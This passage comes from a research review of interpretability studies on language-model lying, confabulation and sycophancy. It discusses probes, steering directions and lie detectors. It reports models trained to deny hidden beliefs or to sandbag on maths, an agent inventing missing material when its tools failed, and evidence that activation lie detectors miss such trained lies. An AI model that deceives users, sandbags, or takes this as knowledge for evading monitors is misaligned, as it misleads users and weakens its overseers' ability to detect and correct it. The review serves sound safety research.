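In both accounts, the signal is about the name and arises before the model has produced an answer. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and that steering with entity features still worked on this wrong fact. The features therefore seem to track familiarity rather than truth. Anthropic similarly cautions that the model may just be guessing what it is likely to know from the entities in the question.

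If a familiar name has switched off the refusal and the model has no stored fact that contradicts its answer, it has no error to override. This fits Huan and colleagues' result, in which a model without the heads needed for instructed lying still gave false answers at close to the ordinary hallucination rate. It also suggests that transfer experiments could mislead. Adding the unknown-entity feature to "Australia" would probably stop a model from lying about the capital, but only because it would decline to answer.

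### Errors on facts the model has

In other confabulations, the model does have the fact. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three models each question six times and counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right. They then put the question in four other settings:

- an instruction to be factual and precise;
- a request for help written in the voice of a made-up persona;
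- a story with typing errors about Bob, a student who only needs to pass a hard test;
- three earlier questions with wrong answers.

The table shows how often the models got known facts wrong. The first percentage in each cell is for TriviaQA and the second is for Natural Questions, another set of general-knowledge questions.

| Setting | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
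| Instruction to be factual | 4.0 / 8.2 | 5.3 / 11.9 | 4.9 / 9.7 |
| Persona | 4.1 / 9.0 | 4.9 / 12.6 | 5.9 / 12.5 |
| Bob's test | 4.2 / 9.0 | 6.2 / 13.9 | 6.4 / 12.3 |
| Earlier wrong answers | 15.9 / 23.5 | 10.6 / 15.7 | 18.3 / 21.8 |

The models made errors even when instructed to be factual. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific, and Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Some of these errors may simply be due to a difference in the prompts, since the knowledge check included three sample questions with answers and the first three settings included only one.

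A further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on facts the models lacked. Because the two kinds of error respond differently to the same intervention, the results of a study that mixes them will depend on the proportion of each.

The size of each group depends on the definition of knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a much looser standard than Simhi and colleagues, counting knowledge as accessible if any tested phrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. It reserves "confabulation" for errors that recur under every phrasing and calls the rest "semantic illusions". A lucky guess can count as knowledge under this standard. A model that picks at random among four plausible cities has a 94%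 chance of naming the right one at least once in ten independent attempts, but only about a one in 4,000 chance of being right six times out of six.

More recent models also make errors of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, then tested separately whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong one and the fact that supported the right one. In a setting the paper labels "Claude-low", the model knew both facts for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly on 19% of those, which accounted for 61% of its errors. Knowing both facts did help, since the figures imply an error rate of about 40% on the remaining questions. In every setting, at most 5.5% of errors were on questions where the model knew neither fact.

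Such errors resemble lies, but the irrelevant text might stop the model from retrieving "Canberra" at all. Alternatively, the model might retrieve "Canberra" and then favour "Sydney" in later layers. Only the second process would resemble an override, and we can't tell which occurred from the model's answers alone. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' activations and could partly distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. The three groups therefore differ internally, but failed retrieval could explain the difference.

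A model can also confabulate without being uncertain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases where a model knows a fact but still answers incorrectly, with certainty above a set threshold. An intervention that makes a model decline to answer when it is uncertain would miss these errors.

### Answering despite uncertainty

Confabulation most resembles an override when a model represents that it doesn't know the answer but gives one anyway. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2B, an older chat model. They discarded every question the model declined to answer and compared its activations just before right and wrong answers. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature activates on statements that something is unknown, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". So some information about uncertainty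 was present before the model answered wrongly. The H-neurons may carry a similar signal.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included ones with no definitive answer, ones about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step ones with a necessary document missing. Just before a model's first word, they calculated

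margin = (highest score of any word that begins an answer) − (highest score of any word that begins an admission of ignorance)

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and this matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but they were still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

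Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a median of 5% of each model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. The components that promote answering tend to come earlier, while those that promote declining tend to come later and often fail to reverse the result. Amplifying the late components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The change mostly made the models decline more often overall, rather than distinguish better between answerable and unanswerable questions.

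The paper concludes that the models answer even though they carry signals that a question is unanswerable. The AUROC describes the whole set of questions, so it doesn't establish this for the ones the models wrongly answered. The margin was positive on those questions, so it didn't indicate that they were unanswerable.

A warning could still exist in the model's individual components, and Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on them to decide when the model should answer. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, mainly because refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, these figures imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. A stricter threshold would have prevented more of these answers but also caused more refusals of answerable questions. At the threshold used, though,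 the classifier found no warning in most of the cases the theory is meant to explain.

The result has the same structure as Pandey's account of sycophancy, in which a signal restrains a behaviour but is sometimes too weak to stop it. The signals may differ in content, since Pandey's heads respond to a false claim and these components respond to a lack of support for any answer. The study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

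### Detecting an unknown subject without declining

A model may have a clear internal signal that it doesn't know an answer, yet the signal may have little effect on what it says. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented subjects, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented subjects.

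To explain the gap, Galeone and colleagues compared two directions for detecting an invented subject with a direction for declining to answer. A model's output layer scores each token using a vector specific to that token. The declining direction was the average of these vectors for words such as "No" and "cannot", minus the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". They built one detection direction the same way, from a list of words that included "Unfortunately" and another that included "Paris". The other was the difference between the model's average activations for invented and real subjects.

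The word-based detection direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the declining direction, and the activation-based one had a cosine of −0.06. Random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Both detection directions are therefore nearly orthogonal to the declining direction. Galeone and colleagues give this as the reason the model can detect an invented subject without declining to answer. The value of 0.12 depends partly on the choice of words, since "It" counts as cautious in one pair of lists and as compliant in the other.

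Steering gave mixed results. Adding the activation-based direction made the model decline less often, so it made up more answers. Adding the word-based one cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on the real subjects. The researchers then rotated the word-based direction 15 degrees towards the declining direction:

d = cos 15° × (detection direction) + sin 15° × (part of the declining direction at right angles to it)

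On new questions, using the rotated direction raised the refusal rate from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It also caused the model to wrongly refuse one of 55 questions about real subjects. Galeone and colleagues did not test the unrotated direction on these questions, so it isn't clear how much the rotation contributed. In a pilot with 20 invented subjects, the model declined to answer about 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

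"Failed control" also seems at odds with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who got the same model to refuse almost every time. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals. But their feature was in layer 22, while Ferrando's clearest features appeared from about layer 9, before important fact-carrying heads in layers 18 and 20. Ferrando and colleagues also added vectors about twice as long as the activations, while Galeone's steering directions were about a fifth as long as the activations. A signal of ignorance may therefore control refusal if an intervention is early or strong enough, and have little effect later.

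The angle doesn't predict what a model will do. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar cosine, 0.20, but declined to answer whenever the subject was invented. Galeone and colleagues call this a double dissociation between detecting and acting. But Llama still answered questions about real subjects, so its refusals must depend on some signal that separates real subjects from invented ones. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the signal takes a route their directions don't capture. They also found that the cosine doesn't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

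Detecting that a subject is invented, even perfectly, does not show that the model represents its answer as false. The length of the name's input vector, before any processing by the model, was enough to classify 83% of the subjects correctly, so part of the signal probably reflects unusual spelling. In Gemma, obscure real subjects were also almost perfectly distinguishable from common ones, which suggests that the signal measures familiarity in general. A direct test would apply a truth probe to the finished statement that a particular city is the capital of Norlandia, and compare its score with those of known falsehoods and correct answers.

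### Verifying what a model believes

Such a comparison needs examples of real lies, which are hard to certify. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It could instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned the reply as a reflex.

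Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most of them, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. The best evidence came from models trained to assume the user is a particular gender and to deny knowing it, because their developers had tested whether the assumption affected answers to other questions. But when Cooney and colleagues tested one model trained to treat users as female, it still assumed they were male 23% of the time.

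Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These models state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. Because the training data included such reasoning, the researchers also looked for effects of the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" uses a different verb ending for a female speaker. Models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

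Lie detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The median balanced accuracy of a standard activation probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. For a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. The standard probe also did no better than guessing when Qwen 3.5 27B was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the gender secret, so its failure reflects the kind of lie as well as the training.

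Many experiments, including MASK, use a simpler check and count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer to a neutral prompt. Smith and colleagues objected that the prompt that produced the contradictory answer may have changed the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues use a similar check for their prompted lies and give the same warning about role-playing prompts.

Errors on known facts pass the same check. Simhi and colleagues found that models got 4% to 14% of known facts wrong in settings that contained no wrong answers and gave no reason to deceive. These errors have little effect on the labels when an instruction to lie makes nearly every answer false. But if mild pressure produces false answers to 20% of known questions, half or more of the supposed lies could be confabulations. A probe trained on those labels would then detect both, making lying and confabulation appear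 to share a mechanism. Researchers could estimate how many of the supposed lies are confabulations by measuring the error rate under a prompt of similar length and style that gives the model no reason to lie.

Errors in the answer key add to the problem. One dataset asks models hazardous-science questions under a prompt that stresses the potential for harm. It labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model normally answers that question correctly. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B examples. Its results conflicted with the key on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the answers labelled as lies may be true.

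Asking the model does not settle the question either, because models can answer falsely about themselves. Without additional training, Llama 3.3 70B, which several of the steering and probing studies used, falsely said yes to four of 22 questions about its objectives and training, including whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to show, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

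Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in all such checks. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have a way to detect the lie, so their test sets contain only lies that are detectable in some setting. For confabulation, the corresponding problem is proving that the model does not represent its answer as false. If a probe finds no sign that a model represents "Sydney" as false, the model may have no such representation, or the representation may be in a layer or direction that the probe did not read.

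## Whether lying on instruction works like lying unprompted

Researchers usually build lying directions and probes from answers that a model gives when told to lie. When it gives those answers, the model is also following an instruction, and perhaps playing a dishonest character. If a lying direction mostly represents obedience or role-play, it may not work when a model lies unprompted. It would also be poor evidence about sycophancy and confabulation, which normally happen without any instruction to say something false.

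Smith and colleagues say experimenters often put chat models in fictional scenes that encourage deception because the models have historically been hard to push into it. They think it is unclear whether a model in such a scene intends to mislead anyone. Regardless of intent, the role-play affects what a direction built from these scenes contains.

### Obedience inside lie detectors

One popular way to build a lie detector starts with a true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Researchers insert it as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. They then train a probe to tell the two cases apart, usually leaving out the last few tokens of the statement. The "dishonest" examples contain no lies, only the start of a true statement after an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe may learn to detect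 the instruction or the disobedience rather than lying.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B. One test separates lying from disobeying. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The probe is then applied to "(13)", which is right but disobeys, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys. All but one had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the disobedient truth as more of a lie than the obedient falsehood. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked truths and lies in the wrong order on another test, so its direction may simply be reversed.

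The other test used personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most of the probes distinguished the persona's false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. However, the prompts alone were enough to separate the two, so von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the persona's prompt. The AUROC then fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for one probe built with the blue-whale recipe, and from 0.90 to 0.33 for the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues.

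Training the probe without instructions to lie doesn't solve the problem. The two versions trained on plain true and false statements scored only 0.07 and 0.11 on the brackets test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training makes honesty one of the rules a model follows, so its activations may represent a falsehood much as they represent any other broken rule.

They remedied this by adding training examples in which the model is told to give a wrong answer, and labelling each reply by whether it was true. The resulting probe scored 1.00 on the brackets test, which is unsurprising given its training, and 0.98 on the harder persona test, which is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B therefore represents truth separately from obedience, but a probe may fail to distinguish them if the two are correlated in the probe's training data.

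### What an instruction to lie changes inside a model

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how an instruction to lie changes a model's activations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, a prompt describing an honest assistant, and a prompt describing a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the dishonest one.

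Probes could predict the model's coming answer under all three prompts, with the best results around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives the instruction and that later layers switch the output, which would be an override. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, and a model that nearly always lies gives the reverse of the truth, so a probe could do equally well by detecting either the truth or the planned answer. Applying the neutral-prompt probe unchanged to the dishonest prompt would show which one it detects. It would still indicate the right answer if it detects the truth, but the wrong one if it detects the planned answer.

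Long and colleagues also compared average sparse autoencoder features under honest, neutral and dishonest prompts. The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same averages, with cosine similarity above 0.95. The dishonest prompt shifted the averages much more, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. A few features were active almost only under one kind of prompt.

Long and colleagues interpret this as a reorientation between truth and lie, but each average combines true and false statements. Lying turns "True" into "False" for some statements and does the opposite for others, so changes tied to the truth of a particular statement would largely cancel. The prompt's effect on every statement would remain, and that could just be a representation of the instruction. A useful control would be a harmless instruction that also reverses the answers, such as one to swap the meanings of "True"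 and "False". They also didn't test whether changing any of these features changes the answer.

In Pandey's experiments, sycophancy shared fewer attention heads with instructed lying than with the true/false contrast. The instruction to lie might also explain this difference.

### How much the wording of the instruction matters

If these probes depend on the instruction, changing its wording should greatly affect their performance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with the blue-whale recipe, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance in Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and 4.5%, respectively.

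Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive and not the content of a statement. But the two classes in this recipe differ only in the instruction, so the probe would depend on the instruction whether or not it detected intent. One of their examples suggests that the probe may track obedience instead. Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that it may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would fit the brackets test and could explain why the same probe did worse than chance on part of MASK.

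They also tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote pairs of instructions for sixteen types, including bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and made a test set for each by prompting Gemma either to deceive in that way or not to. The matched probe ranked in the top three for only eight of the sixteen types, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the standard probe for twelve types.

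The probes therefore pick up something specific to each type, but they also overlap. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so the sixteen instructions may produce far fewer distinct directions.

Natarajan and colleagues didn't steer or ablate anything, so their results are evidence about detection, not cause. Every lie in the sixteen test sets was requested, so the results also don't show whether a probe for requested bluffs would detect an unrequested one.

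### The same model with and without an instruction

The most direct comparison is in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, where Luikham (2026) studied both kinds of lying in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt describes a situation and states a fact, and the user then asks about that fact.

In an instructed example, the model operates a fleet of delivery vehicles, one of which needed remote manual help with a delivery. The user asks whether the vehicle completed the delivery autonomously, and the prompt tells the model to deceive by fabrication. In an uninstructed example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. The prompt doesn't tell the model to lie, but it gives the model a reason to, because reporting the failure would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines.

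Because the prompt contains the fact, a false answer is unlikely to be a confabulation. Luikham treats fabrication and omission separately, and omission isn't lying in the strict sense. GPT-4.1 mini scored replies from 0 to 100 on both. Without an instruction, the tested model seldom fabricated (an average score of 6.2) but often omitted something (49.7).

Luikham computed directions for instructed and uninstructed deception by subtracting averages. At layer 35 of 80, the two directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Both are far above chance (about 0.01), but the overlap is partial, since a cosine of 0.52 means only about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

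Probes carried over well in both directions, but better from uninstructed deception to instructed:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uninstructed | Instructed | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Uninstructed | Uninstructed | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Uninstructed | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Part of the gap arises because the uninstructed test is harder. Even a probe trained on uninstructed deception scored only 0.93 on it, and the probe trained on instructed deception reached 96% of that score. The asymmetry is much clearer when the probes have to name the type of deception. The probe trained on instructed deception recognised 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of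 uninstructed omissions, while the probe trained on uninstructed deception recognised 100% and 92% of the instructed ones.

The instructed directions usually had the stronger effect in steering. The table shows average deception scores after Luikham subtracted each direction in layers 19 to 32.

| Prompts and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Uninstructed direction subtracted |
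|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Uninstructed, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed, fabrication | about 92 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed, omission | about 80 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Adding the instructed fabrication direction to uninstructed prompts raised the score from 6.2 to 84.8, compared with 45.9 for the uninstructed direction. The exception was uninstructed omission, for which its own direction worked slightly better both ways. Luikham's explanation for the instructed direction's larger effect is that an explicit instruction makes deception "loud" in the activations, which gives a more forceful direction.

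The fall from 6.2 to 1.3 is hard to interpret because there was so little uninstructed fabrication to suppress. Luikham therefore looked only at the scenarios where the model had fabricated, with a score of at least 50. Subtracting the instructed direction brought 96.6% of them below 50, compared with 86.2% for the uninstructed direction. Random directions brought 35% below 50 on average, perhaps because many of these replies were easy to change.

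Both directions clearly beat the random ones, but the percentages correspond to 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios, too small a sample to rank the two. The test measured only fabrication, so a reply that withheld the fact could also count as honest. All of these results come from one model, in scenarios written by GPT-5 mini.

The result shows that the instructed direction represents more than obedience to an order to lie, since these scenarios contained no such order. But Luikham built the direction by contrasting instructions to deceive with an instruction to be honest, so subtracting it may work like telling the model to be honest. That could reduce many kinds of lies, even if they have different causes. The same doubt applies to honesty steering on MASK, where the direction came from similar instructions.

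### Where to read a lie and where to prevent one

Luikham's probes generally worked best on the tokens of the reply, while the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe for uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The model hasn't started its answer by then and may not be committed to a lie. Once it is writing, the activations contain the lie itself, which is much easier to detect.

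That probably also makes the reply a worse source of steering directions. A direction taken from the reply mixes whatever led to the lie with its results, such as the wording of a false answer, and subtracting it disturbs the model's writing. Luikham measured the disturbance with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity was 4.8 without steering, between 7 and 8 after subtracting the fabrication directions taken from the last prompt token, and between 44 and 48 after subtracting those taken from the reply. Subtracting the uninstructed direction taken from the reply even increased uninstructed fabrication, from 6.2 to 20.4.

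A direction from the last prompt token can steer the model even though a probe detects almost nothing there. The probe has to classify each case separately, and variation between scenarios easily hides a small difference. Averaging many cases can recover that difference. Luikham then scales every direction to the same length, so even a tiny difference becomes a strong intervention.

The model gave one reply per scenario, so the honest and deceptive examples came from different scenarios. The direction may therefore partly represent how tempting a scenario is, rather than a decision to lie.

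At the last prompt token, the instructed and uninstructed directions were also nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Both were measured at layer 35, just above the layers Luikham steered. If the angles are similar in the steered layers, the overlap in the reply doesn't explain why steering carries over between the settings.

Research on agents also suggests that uninstructed deception develops gradually. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. Without being told to deceive, it sometimes invented the missing material instead of reporting the failure. Detectors that read its activations did little better than chance on the earliest steps (an average AUROC of 0.51) and reached 0.80 after ten steps. If the model had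 been instructed to lie, there would be something to detect from the start.

Li and colleagues then steered runs that a detector had flagged, using a direction built only from uninstructed runs, and 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs ended honestly. They didn't test a direction built from instructed runs, so it is unknown whether one would have worked better, as it usually did in Luikham's experiments.

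### Lies that come from training

A model can also lie when the prompt contains neither an instruction nor an incentive. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do this, and lie detectors mostly failed on them. But on prompted lies, across 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. A detector that works well on a stronger model's prompted lies may therefore still miss lies that come from training.

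*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that were already censored, rather than models trained to lie for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Qwen3 models often give false answers to ordinary questions about these topics, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

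The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely, and also asked the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the same questions. They sampled ten replies to each question. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty, which here includes accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the reply contradicted a list of known facts.

Their honesty direction came from instructed pairs. A user asks for either accurate or false information, and the same statement follows. They compared steering along it with several other methods:

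| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: replies with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: replies with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Honesty steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Training on honest answers about other topics | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
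| Sixteen truthful answers placed in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Continuing a plain text with no chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |

In the larger model, steering cut the share of replies with a falsehood by about a third, though two methods that need no access to activations did better. In the smaller model, steering raised the honesty score because refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.7% and the replies mentioned more of the true facts, not because there were fewer falsehoods. Training on honest answers gave the smaller model its highest score.

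The comparison with the system prompt bears on the doubt about Luikham's result. In Qwen3-32B, a system prompt instructing the model to be completely honest hardly changed the share of replies with a falsehood, while steering reduced it by 12 points, so steering there must do more than imitate the instruction. It may still work by weakening the censorship, without engaging any general mechanism for honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made Qwen3-32B more honest, as did training on one ordinary chat dataset. Adding random noise to the activations had little effect, so not every disturbance works.

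It is also unclear how many of these answers are lies, because training may have taught the models to recite an official account by reflex, without representing it as false. The models can usually recognise the falsehoods when asked. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own replies as if another model had written them, it sorted true from false with a balanced accuracy of 86%, close to the 92% of an uncensored model. But it may have worked this out only when asked, so the test doesn't establish that it represented the falsehoods as false while answering.

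Probes trained on the instructed pairs come closer to testing this. They reached a balanced accuracy of 71% in Qwen3-32B and 83% in the smaller model, so the censored replies share something with false statements made on request. But in Qwen3-32B, the probe also flagged 43% of the truthful replies. Probe accuracy was higher in the smaller model, even though steering had failed to reduce falsehoods there.

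## Whether post-training separates sycophancy from lying

Nearly all the models in these experiments are chat assistants. Their developers pretrained a base model to continue text, then post-trained it on sample conversations and on preferences between answers. Any link between sycophancy and lying could arise in either stage, and post-training could also weaken a link that pretraining created. The results of two comparisons of models before and after post-training seem to conflict. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods, while Pandey found that sycophancy and the true/false contrast still share attention heads afterward.

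### From base model to chat assistant

Ying and colleagues repeated their probe-transfer test on base models, leaving out the ethical statements. The truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, and probes trained on sycophancy also did worse on factual statements after post-training. An AUROC of 0.74 is only about halfway between guessing (0.5) and perfect separation (1.0), so the link was not strong even in the base models.

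The result is less secure in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where sycophancy and other falsehoods separated only when Ying and colleagues raised the probes' regularisation (a penalty on large weights) from 0.0001 to 1.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But their larger chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, rarely gave in to users in either their test or Pandey's.

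Behavioural measurements don't fit the suggestion well either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 base and post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence in favour of a wrong option, and measured how much of the right answer's lead the sentence removed:

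lead = log P(right answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = (lead without the suggestion) − (lead with it)

A professor's endorsement of an option moved the base models toward it by about one unit more than a sentence that merely mentioned it. Post-training increased this difference to between two and four units in Qwen2.5-7B but left it roughly unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B. Deference to an expert grew more in Qwen, where the probes gave less reliable evidence that post-training separates sycophancy from lying.

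Yao and colleagues also found that post-training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger. Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 20%, a lead of 1.1, while the chat version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. If a user's claim that the answer is Sydney reduces each lead by 2, the base model changes its answer but the chat model doesn't. So a chat model can look less sycophantic because it is more confident, even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

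Ying and colleagues took their sycophantic examples from answers that a model had switched, so the probe comparison may use different kinds of examples from the base and chat models. If the chat model switches mostly when the user has changed its estimate of the correct answer, a truth probe would do worse on that model even if post-training had not changed how it represents falsehood.

Post-training appears to leave the true/false direction itself in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on true and false statements in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. On six sets of statements, these probes were within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the chat version. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction also changed its "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as steering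 with the chat model's own direction.

Post-training changed the direction for refusing harmful requests. Ablating the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's refusal direction left them at 95%. If post-training also changed part of the sycophancy direction but not the true/false direction, truth probes would transfer less well to sycophancy.

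Some of the sycophancy direction probably survives post-training, though. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took sycophancy vectors from base OLMo-3 at different points in its pretraining and added them to the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The vectors from the five earliest points all raised its sycophancy score, by 2.8 to 8.5 points, but only two of the increases were statistically significant.

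### From one chat model to the next

Pandey's largest comparison is between two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. They have the same base weights, but Meta updated the post-training for Llama-3.3-70B. The last row of the table adds the effect of ablation to each model's normal rate of agreement.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users | 39% | 3.5% |
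| Heads shared by sycophancy and the true/false contrast, out of the top 72 for each | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement when the sycophancy direction is ablated | 10.5 points | 27 points |
| Agreement after ablation | 49.5% | 30.5% |

Pandey concludes that the update "masks rather than removes" the shared circuit. The head counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each is the number of heads that two tasks share within one model. The 51 heads in the newer model may not be among the 57 in the older one.

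Removing the direction increases agreement in both models, and more so in Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that the direction normally reduces agreement, so "masks" may also be the wrong word. The newer model may therefore be less sycophantic partly because it makes more use of its error signal. Something else must have changed too, because the newer model still agreed 19 points less often than the older one with the direction removed from both. It may, for example, be more confident in its answers.

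Head overlap also persists when sycophancy rises. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B. The correlation between the head rankings for sycophancy and for the true/false contrast was 0.848 in Zephyr and 0.846 in Mistral. The number of heads the two tasks share is therefore a poor guide to how often a model is sycophantic.

Pandey examined only one base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that model, sycophancy and lying shared 7 of their top 15 heads, compared with 11 of the top 19 in the chat version. Pandey infers that post-training strengthens an existing structure. The overlap is clear enough before post-training, but there is little sign that post-training strengthens it, because the two versions' lists differ in length and the overlap is about ten times chance in both.

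### Training against sycophancy

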